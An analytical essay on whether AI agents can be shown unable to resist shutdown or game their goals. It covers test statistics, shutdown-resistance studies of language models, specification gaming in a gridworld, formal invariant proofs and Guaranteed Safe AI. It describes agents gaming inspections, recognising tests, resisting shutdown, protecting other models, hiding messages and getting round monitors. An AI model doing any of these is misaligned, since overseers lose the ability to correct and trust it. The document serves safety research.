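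Using an inspector is the most useful of these arrangements, because the owner's decision still depends on whether something is wrong. The report's wording no longer matters, but the robot can still act before the visit. If it knows when the inspector is coming, it can clear the fire exit that morning and block it again in the afternoon. The inspector will find nothing wrong, and the owner will probably leave the goal as it is.

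## What tests in chosen environments can show

Tests of a constrained agent can mislead if the agent prepares for them. For example, if a robot clears a fire exit for the morning of an inspection, the inspector learns only how the exit looked that morning. Tests can also mislead when the agent hides nothing, because the tester watched too few runs or chose an environment where the unwanted strategy brings no benefit.

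### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the parcel robot completes 1,000 test jobs and never covers its off switch. If the jobs are independent and the robot covers the switch in a fraction p of all such jobs, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. After n clean trials, the upper limit is about

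3/n.

The rule is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, and say it applies to samples of more than 30.

A limit of 0.3% still allows up to 3,000 cases in a million jobs. To lower the limit to one case in a million, the tester would need three million jobs without a case. Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that test sets for language models typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day.

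"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" describes a way to predict rare failures from a small test. The method estimates the probability that each query will produce the bad behaviour, rather than recording only whether it did, and uses the ten highest probabilities to predict how high the worst ones will be in a much larger set. When it used 900 queries to predict the risk in 90,000, 86% of its forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. But both this method and the 3/n rule assume that the queries in the test and in use come from the same distribution, so a thousand clean ten-step jobs put no limit on what the robot does in 100-step jobs.

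Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean record should shift our belief from one hypothesis to another. In one example, a system misbehaves either once in 1,000 trials or once in 2,000. The probability of 520 clean trials is 59% in the first case and 77% in the second, so a clean record only slightly favours the lower rate. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same record favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Clean records are therefore much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones.

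Blocking is the extreme case because it implies a rate of exactly zero. If the parcel robot can't cover its switch, it is certain to complete 1,000 jobs without covering it, but the chance is still 99.9% if it covers the switch an average of once in a million jobs.

Even a known rate of zero would not establish blocking, because the 1,000 jobs are a sample of what one policy does and blocking concerns every policy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly argues that alignment research has to demonstrate what nobody can make a system do, whereas mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do.

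The count also depends on what the tester looks for. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a trial reports no harm. A tester who checks only for a blanket over the switch will record no problem if the robot stacks parcels in front of the switch instead.

### Five explanations for the same result

A robot that never covers its switch may be unable to, may have nothing to gain, or may face a penalty that outweighs the gain. It may also not have discovered how, or it may have recognised the test. Researchers could test each explanation with a different experiment.

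| Why the switch stays uncovered | What the tester changes | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Covering it is impossible | Trains a second robot that earns points only for covering the switch | The second robot never succeeds |
| Covering it is pointless on this job | Lengthens the job or raises the value of a parcel | The robot starts covering the switch |
| Covering it costs too much | Removes the penalty and keeps the job the same | The robot starts covering the switch |
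| The robot has not found out how | Demonstrates the action or trains the robot for longer | The robot starts covering the switch |
| The robot recognises the test | Makes the test look like ordinary work | The robot starts covering the switch |

Removing the penalty shows whether the robot leaves the switch alone because of the penalty or because covering it is pointless. Without the penalty, the robot would cover the switch on a ten-step job but would still leave it alone on a two-step job, where covering it gains nothing. Lengthening the job doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because a fixed penalty also fails as the stakes grow.

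Two explanations can also be true at once. If the penalty is too high and the robot has never discovered the action, removing the penalty alone will change nothing, so the tester has to remove the penalty and demonstrate the action in the same experiment.

If a designer credits the robot at shutdown for its undelivered parcels, the robot has no motive to prevent shutdown, even when jobs are longer or parcels are more valuable. Tests that vary only those factors can't distinguish it from a robot that can't reach its switch. Testing the second robot in the first row can distinguish the two cases, because it has the same actions but a different goal. If it covers the switch even once, that strategy is not blocked.

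If the second robot fails, its training may have been too weak. The tester can check this by giving it the same training in a warehouse where the switch is known to be within reach. Kaur's calculations show why this check is useful. If a procedure provokes the bad behaviour in 90% of trials when a system is unsafe and 10% when it is safe, one failure to provoke it favours safety by a factor of nine. A passive test that finds the behaviour in one in 1,000 prompts when the system is unsafe and one in 2,000 when it is safe would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence. But a procedure that provokes the behaviour equally often in both cases provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

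Even a strong search leaves some policies untried. Ruling them all out takes a proof or an exhaustive check of a model.

### When an agent recognises the test

More tests of the same kind can't expose an agent that behaves well only during tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a version of this in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. If every test contains signs that it is a test, an agent that complies only when it notices such signs produces the same results, with the same probabilities, as an agent that always complies, so nothing the tester records can distinguish them.

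Santos-Grueiro also built an example by fine-tuning a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. The model complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation, but less reliably when the prompt only implied one. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but not how common such models are.

The theorem limits what tests can reveal about an agent's motives. It does not affect a proof that a transition is missing, since an agent can't make an impossible move even if it recognises that nobody is watching. But it could affect the search for a counterexample, because a capable AI asked to find a way to the switch might fail on purpose.

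### A cleaning robot that covers dirt

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tests a simulated robot that moves around a grid of 25 cells. Four cells contain dirt and one contains a disposal bin. The robot can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or it can cover dirt with a rug. The designer wants the dirt in the bin, but a cheap sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, so covering dirt raises the reading as much as picking it up does.

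Covering dirt is an example of specification gaming, in which an agent earns its reward in a way the designer did not intend. It is not one of Bostrom's convergent goals, but a robot that stops covering dirt raises the same question as one that leaves its switch alone.

Osei trained one robot on changes in the sensor reading, with some guidance towards the dirt and the bin. A second robot had the same training but also lost 2 points whenever it covered dirt, and 2 points if it ended a run still carrying dirt. The table describes each robot's final run, which lasted 40 steps.

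| | Sensor reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading (maximum 24) | 23 | 23 |
| Times the robot covered dirt | 2 | 0 |
| Units delivered to the bin (out of 4) | 0 | 2 |

The second robot stopped covering dirt but did not finish cleaning. Osei blames inefficient movement near the edges of the grid and says that the robot abandoned no dirt. The paper's figures suggest otherwise, because they include one unit of cost for this robot although it covered no dirt. This means that it ended the run still carrying dirt. The first robot's figures are also inconsistent. The sensor reading rose from 20 to 23, but the paper lists a gain of two.

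The penalty discouraged covering dirt but did not block it. Covering a cell earned 1 point from the sensor and incurred a 2-point penalty. If the sensor had given 3 points per cell, a robot with no time left to reach the bin would have gained 1 point by covering a cell. Osei did not report a test with higher rewards.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty either. The second robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and demonstrations of honest cleaning made up half of each training batch. Osei added them because a robot exploring at random easily finds the rug but rarely completes the whole sequence of picking up dirt, carrying it and dropping it in the bin. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's performance on the real task fell back towards the first robot's. The penalty was evidently not enough to teach the robot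 to clean.

Both robots trained and ran on a single fixed layout, and Osei makes no claim about other layouts. The results describe only one trained robot of each kind. If we count each training run as one trial, n is 1, and the 95% upper limit on the share of runs that would produce a robot that covers dirt is 95%.

Osei also proves a result that does not depend on the training. Let the cost be the number of times the robot covers dirt, plus one if it ends the run carrying some. Then, in every run,

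gain in sensor reading = units delivered + cost.

Each unit that disappears from the sensor's view ends up under a rug, in the bin or in the robot, so if a hard cap keeps the cost at or below K, the robot must deliver at least the sensor gain minus K. This bound holds for any policy, including one where the robot never moves and has no gain and no deliveries. The result therefore limits deception of the sensor but doesn't guarantee a clean floor.

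Removing the rug action would block covering. To keep the total cost at zero, the designer would also have to stop the robot from picking up dirt that it had no time to deliver. Osei suggests enforcing a cap by removing actions or ending the run early, but leaves the experiment for later work. Osei adds that the proof depends on the robot carrying only one unit at a time, so that each unit has exactly one of the three fates. The equation may not hold where a robot can handle several units at once.

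### Instrumental reasoning during training

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed one language model through its training. They used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written tasks in six categories, including evading shutdown, making copies of itself and pretending to share its developers' aims. A second model, GPT-4o, scores each response from 0 to 1 for instrumental reasoning, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as a case of it.

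The model was OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers have released versions from many stages of training. It was trained first on example answers, then on comparisons between better and worse answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding.

| Stage | Tasks with instrumental reasoning |
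|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 25.0% |
| After learning from comparisons | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

Between the first and last stages, 13 tasks changed from a case to a non-case and three changed the other way. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% after the first stage to 22.4% in the final version. The paper's abstract and main text give different p-values for the fall in the smaller model, but all are below 0.05.

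The rates depend heavily on the judge. When Alparslan and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the same responses, it agreed with the first judge on 68.75% of them on average. Agreement was 88% for the final version but only 55% at step 200, where the rate was highest, so the drop from the first stage is better supported than the size of the peak. Responses were also limited to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). If later versions reasoned at greater length, some responses may have been cut off before stating a plan.

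Alparslan and colleagues suggest that solving mathematics problems gives a model little direct reason to seek resources or preserve itself. They also acknowledge that training may have made the model less likely to express such reasoning without removing whatever produces it. A test of written answers can't distinguish between these explanations.

The training did not remove any options from the model, so the results are not evidence of blocking. The final version still produced nine cases in 76 tasks. The study is evidence against the expectation that more reinforcement learning always brings more instrumental reasoning. It also suggests that when developers test matters, because testing only the first and last versions would have missed the rise in between.

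### Shutdown tests on language models

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of math problems and told it partway through that its next step would trigger a shutdown. They counted the model as compliant only if it took that step immediately. Saving its work first counted as a failure, so the failure rates overstate resistance to shutdown.

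| Conditions | Immediate compliance in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the model has finished its task | 100% |

By the 3/n rule, each perfect score puts the failure rate below about 0.3% in that exact set-up. But the clearer instructions changed what the model chose without removing any of its possible actions, so the results are evidence that the model was discouraged from resisting or had no motive to resist. Google DeepMind does not claim that the instructions would work in other environments. Palisade Research, which introduced the original test, found that its own clearer instructions did not eliminate resistance.

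Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour more simply than a survival drive does. A commenter on the post objected that the model may have seen that avoiding shutdown would help it finish the problems, and merely given more weight to explicit instructions. The last row of the table shows that Gemini did not resist shutdown after finishing the problems. This is evidence against survival as a final goal, which would still have given it a reason to resist. But it is what we would expect if Gemini valued survival only as a means to finishing the problems, since it would no longer have had that reason.

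Results also depend on what the prompt emphasizes and which model is threatened. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes another study, by a Google DeepMind team, in which scheming or sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when the prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz also left out such language, but they tested whether models would protect *another* model from shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of good relations with the other model. A tester who threatened only the model itself might have missed this behavior.

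*ShutdownMod* tests how a model responds to a shutdown request inserted into a recording of an agent's work. Its main experiment covers seven models, with 50 tasks from each of two software benchmarks and 50 real conversations between developers and coding agents. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator, which they could not do in an earlier experiment. The researchers also planted fake requests in files that the models read, to see whether the models would obey them. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, one of the two benchmarks.

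| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Obeyed a planted request (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5 almost always complied when it had the signature check, but failed to comply almost a quarter of the time without it. A limit calculated from the tests with the check would have been badly wrong for the tests without it. Some of these failures may have been sensible, because a model that can't tell who sent a request has reason to suspect an attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored real requests, but it also obeyed most of the fake ones. Suspicion doesn't explain all the failures, though, because 61% of those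 in the developer conversations came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

The developer conversations also show why independence matters. Four of the seven models complied in all 3,000 of their tests. If those tests were independent, the upper limit on each model's failure rate would be 0.1%. But each conversation supplied 60 tests, and responses within a conversation may be very similar. If only the 50 conversations count as independent, the upper limit on the share of conversations in which a model would fail at least once is about 6%.

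The researchers estimated how recognisable the tests were by asking two other AI models how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. After the shutdown request, their average estimate was 0.79 for the developer conversations and at least 0.95 for the benchmarks. Qwen failed more often in the conversations than on SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks, while DeepSeek failed less often. The settings also differed in how they delivered and scored the requests, so we can't tell from these results whether any model behaved better because it recognised a test.

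Every test in *ShutdownMod* gives the model a chance to keep working, since compliance could not be measured otherwise. A perfect score can therefore be evidence that a model chooses to comply, but not that it is unable to do otherwise. The tests also begin only after someone sends a request, so an agent that talked its operator out of sending one would count as fully compliant.

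## What a claim of blocking must establish

A language model that accepts every shutdown request in a test has chosen to comply each time. A designer who claims that an agent is unable to resist shutdown needs an argument that also covers choices the agent has never made and situations where nobody has observed it.

### Seven criteria

The criteria in this table are a synthesis, not an established standard.

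| What a claim of blocking must establish | Failure this prevents |
|---|---|
| The claim defines the strategy by its effect, not its name | The designer forbids covering the switch, and the robot stacks parcels in front of it |
| The claim states its environment class | Someone relies on a proof about a one-door warehouse in a warehouse with two doors |
| The claim holds for every policy, including one chosen to defeat it | The designer takes one well-behaved robot as proof that no robot could misbehave |
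| The claim covers sequences of steps, copies and helpers | Each step is harmless alone, or a second robot does what the first may not |
| No permitted transition changes the mechanism that enforces the rule | The robot switches off the monitor and then does as it likes |
| The model includes every transition that is possible in reality | The proof is correct, but the real warehouse has an exit that the model leaves out |
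| Useful work remains possible | The robot obeys every rule because it can't move |

Most of these requirements draw on earlier work: Yudkowsky on substitute strategies, Heck and colleagues on the environments a shield covers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* on covering every policy, Melo and colleagues on sequences of steps, and Schneider on monitors that a program can't alter. The requirement for a complete model comes from the Guaranteed Safe AI research programme, described below.

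### Proof by invariant

An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every possible transition. If an invariant rules out the forbidden effect, no policy can produce that effect, because every run of every policy is a series of those transitions.

Suppose an agent must never hold more than 5 units of some resource. The state records how many units the agent holds and whether enforcement is on. While enforcement is on, a gate refuses to give the agent another unit once it holds 5. While enforcement is off, the gate lets everything through. The agent starts with no units and with enforcement on. The invariant is:

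Enforcement is on, and the agent holds at most 5 units.

To prove it, we assume that the statement is true before each transition and check that it is still true afterwards.

| Transition | When it is available | Why the invariant stays true |
|---|---|---|
| Gain one unit | The agent holds fewer than 5 units, or enforcement is off | Enforcement is on, so the agent held at most 4 units and now holds at most 5 |
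| Use one unit | The agent holds at least one unit | The agent holds fewer units than before |
| Wait | Always | Nothing has changed |

None of these transitions affects enforcement, so the proof is complete. Three checks cover runs of every length, whatever the agent wants.

The words "enforcement is on" are necessary. The shorter statement "the agent holds at most 5 units" is true in every state the agent can reach, but it fails the first check. An agent that holds 5 units with enforcement off satisfies the shorter statement, but it can then gain a sixth unit and violate it. The agent can never hold 5 units with enforcement off, but the proof has to establish this.

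Now suppose we add a maintenance command that lets the agent switch enforcement off. The invariant is true before the command and false after it, so the proof fails. A failed proof doesn't always mean that the agent can break the limit, because a different invariant might work. But here the agent can break it in seven steps, by switching enforcement off and then gaining six units.

The designer could repair the proof by weakening the statement to "if enforcement is on, the agent holds at most 5 units". The weaker statement passes every check as long as the agent can't switch enforcement back on. But it is also true of an agent that has switched enforcement off and holds a thousand units.

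### A true invariant that misses the strategy

Suppose we remove the maintenance command and instead let the agent transfer 3 units to a partner, who holds them and uses them as the agent asks.

| Step | Agent holds | Partner holds for the agent | Agent controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain 5 units | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Transfer 3 units | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Gain 3 units | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The invariant is true throughout. A transfer leaves enforcement on and reduces what the agent holds, so the new transition passes the check too. Each further transfer and refill adds 3 units to what the agent controls, bringing the total to 38 after ten more rounds. The proof is correct, but the designer wanted to limit what the agent controls and wrote a rule that limits only what it holds.

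A better gate would refuse another unit once the agent and its partner have 5 between them. The invariant would then be that enforcement is on and the two together hold at most 5 units. A transfer between them doesn't change the total, so the gate allows it. But the gate has to be able to read the partner's account. If the partner can gain units from elsewhere, the model has to include those transitions and the gate has to control them. Copies of the agent create the same problem, since ten copies with 5 units each hold 50 in total. If the gate can't read other accounts, the designer can forbid transfers altogether, but then the agent can't pay a supplier.

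These invariants also don't show that the agent can do its job, because an agent that only waits satisfies all of them. Showing that the agent is useful takes only one permitted policy that completes the work, whereas a claim of blocking has to hold for every policy. With a limit of 5 units, the agent can do a job that uses 12 units one at a time, but not one that needs 6 at once.

### The Standing Invariants study

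In a larger system, a program can do the checking. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) applies this approach to Antahkarana, an openly available runtime (software that runs AI agents and connects them to tools). The rules kept across releases are the "Standing Invariants" in the paper's subtitle. When an agent proposes an action, a component called the control ring either rejects it or issues a single-use token for it. The parts of the system that affect the outside world accept no action without a token.

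Soni built a simplified model of this mechanism and had a program visit every state the model could reach. In none of the 291 states had an action gone through without a valid token. Two later models each have 273 reachable states. One models the system's memory, and its invariants include a rule that forgetting a fact also removes everything derived from it. The other models an agent that plans and uses tools, and its invariants require the agent to stay within a budget and never grant itself permission to write.

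A faulty checker might approve everything, so Soni also gave it models that were broken on purpose. One of the four broken memory models let the system forget a fact but keep records derived from it. The checker rejected all four, along with five broken versions of the agent model, and returned the shortest series of steps that led to each violation. In the original 291-state model, an action bypassed the control ring in four steps and an agent reused a token in five.

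This is good evidence that the checker can catch the kinds of mistake Soni planted, but the checker can't reveal a transition that nobody put in the model. If such a checker were run on the 5-unit system without a partner, it would visit six states and find no violation. It would also catch a broken version in which the gate allowed a sixth unit. But it would miss the transfer, because the model would not contain one.

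Soni also protects the enforcing mechanism from the agent. The system can propose changes to its own rules, but the proposal format can't refer to the components that evaluate proposals, so the agent can't use a proposal to change them. The system can tighten a rule without a person's approval if the change passes a fixed series of tests, but a person must approve any loosening. The agent might still persuade that person to approve a looser rule.

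The restrictions still allowed useful work. In one run on real hardware, a small language model adopted a strategy of its own that raised its accuracy from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected another change that only made the model more confident. Together, the checks added 0.021 milliseconds to each request.

Soni states that the model used in the proofs covers the rules for issuing and using tokens, but not the learned component that scores proposed actions or the language model that generates them. The proofs therefore show that every action in the model needs approval, but not that the control ring approves only harmless actions. An agent could still gather resources through a series of approved purchases.

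The model is also a small version of the system, and Soni leaves a proof for systems of unlimited size to future work. An invariant that passes a check for each transition could provide such a proof. If the limit in the earlier example were a million units, a program would have to visit 1,000,001 states, but the same three checks would be enough.

To keep the model close to the software, Soni replays records of the system's behaviour through the model and treats any record the model rejects as a failure. The model accepted a million artificial records of legal behaviour and rejected a record of a bypass. Soni says such checks reduce the gap between model and code but don't remove it. The original invariants held through six further releases, which is evidence that the method survives changes to the software but doesn't prove they will hold in future releases. All the results come from Soni's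 own tests.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose proofs that extend beyond software to the effects of an AI system on the world. Omohundro, who doubted that barriers would hold a sufficiently intelligent system, is one of the co-authors. Their approach has three components:

- A world model describes what would happen as a result of each thing the AI might do.
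- A safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and provides evidence that other people can examine.

Without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs. It could prove that the parcel robot never issues the command "cover the switch", but not that the switch always works. To define a strategy by its effect, a designer therefore has to describe the robot's surroundings as well as its program.

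The verifier can provide a proof or a limit on the probability of failure. If it checks every output before the output takes effect, its guarantee, like a shield's, covers every policy, however the AI was trained. A proof about a particular neural network covers only that network and has to be repeated after retraining.

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification. Where possible, it should overestimate what could happen. The model can safely include some impossible transitions, because a proof that covers them also covers the real ones, but it is unsafe to use if it leaves out a real transition.

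*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the original paper, explains that such a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model might state only that a temperature will stay below 50. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people similarly, with a model that allows each person a range of behaviour and a verifier that checks the whole range. In the transfer example, it is enough for the designer to assume that the partner might use the units for the agent, and so to count them. The designer doesn't have to predict whether the partner will.

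This caution can make an agent less useful. Suppose a laboratory wants to ensure that a machine never makes a virus that infects people. The post suggests checking whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, which is much simpler than modelling a whole body. But it acknowledges that this rule would also exclude some helpful gene therapies.

The same post suggests specifying the task separately from the safety rule. The designer then looks for a way to reach a goal while avoiding forbidden states, which engineers call a reach-avoid problem. An agent that stands still avoids the forbidden states but fails the test because it doesn't reach the goal.

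An AI might also hide a message to a person or a successor in an answer that passes every check. The post's remedy is to prove that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. But these bits add up over many tasks. An AI with 20 tasks could send any of 2²⁰ (about a million) messages by choosing which tasks to decline.

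### The gap between model and world

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather spend the effort studying the threats directly.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to physical machines. His example is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make its software fail. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the program. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so this kind of verification does not address the other 80% or so.

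He also doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats or measure the world well enough to start such a model. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, whereas predicting how a new virus affects people might require simulating a whole body for years. This objection is strong against exact prediction but weaker against conservative models, which don't need to predict everything a virus would do.

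In a comment on Dickson's post, Omohundro replies that engineers don't have to verify existing systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He wants to prove that secure hardware limits an AI's computing power and its ability to copy itself. Another commenter objects that an AI could build its own equipment in a hidden place. Omohundro agrees that this could be a huge problem, and says his long-term designs require all AIs to run on one proven infrastructure. A limit on copying therefore blocks copying only where every computer the AI could use enforces it.

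Another objection in the same discussion is that a program might send a series of ordinary requests to a database on the internet and trigger a bug that nobody knows about. To rule this out, the proof would need to include the code of every system the program might contact. A designer could cut the program off from all of these systems, but then it couldn't do much of its work.

Even a verified program can fail because of the machine it runs on. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In the 5-unit example, the record that says "enforcement is on" is stored in memory. If an agent can alter that memory through a hardware fault, it can switch enforcement off in a way the model does not include. In 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems from environments thought to be isolated, so a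 proof that assumed isolation would not have shown what those agents could reach.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. They also give a simple way to account for error. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the real system meets the specification with a probability of at least

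(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 0.1%, this is about 99% for 10 steps, 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000 steps. These are lower limits, since a wrong model does not always lead to a violation. To guarantee 95% over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be at most about 0.005%.

It is hard to estimate ε for an agent that looks for weaknesses. An estimate based on ordinary work may be far too low for the unusual states such an agent steers toward. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate prediction alone does not establish that a world model is safe. A model that correctly predicts 999 out of 1,000 moves may still be wrong about the one that disables the switch. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning world models that a verifier can analyse and whose errors engineers can measure. Such measurements would be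 useful for blocking only if they also covered the states an agent might seek out.

As a second safeguard, supporters propose a monitor that compares what happens with what the model predicts and switches to a simpler backup controller if the two differ. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design in which the main controller may act only while the backup could still bring the system to safety. The verifier then has to look only a couple of steps ahead.

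This helps if the error becomes visible in time and the agent can't disable the backup. But in the transfer example, a monitor that tracks only the agent's account would miss the error, because that account rises and falls between 0 and 5 as the model predicts while the partner's account keeps growing.

### What has happened since 2024

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a programme based on similar ideas, called Safeguarded AI. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) put the programme's budget at £59 million and reported that nine teams would develop safety guarantees for areas such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing. One Oxford project was about coordinating millions of devices on the electricity grid, including heat pumps and car batteries.

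ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the programme would no longer fund a team to develop specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple, then its director, said general models had improved so quickly that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway. The programme turned to building better tools for mathematical proof, with a formally verified firewall as its leading test case.

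Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* reported in May 2026 that ARIA had moved £18 million to those tools. The original plan was also to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme, which ends in late 2027, has turned towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme has yet to demonstrate the original approach for a general AI system acting in an open environment, though these changes don't show that the approach is impossible.

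Software verification has made more concrete progress. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, citing Ars Technica, describes a four-week project in which AI agents helped prove security properties of the Signal messaging protocol. They found no new flaws in the parts they checked. When the researchers applied the same method to old versions with known flaws, the proof correctly failed. Like Soni's broken models, this failure is evidence that the method can detect real mistakes. The project did not cover the whole Signal app, and people still reviewed the work at key stages.

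People still have to decide what to prove, however fast the proofs become. Ammann expects that as AI agents do more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will need to check carefully. An AI could prove in seconds that the agent in the earlier example never holds more than 5 units, but someone would still have to notice that the rule should have limited what the agent controls.
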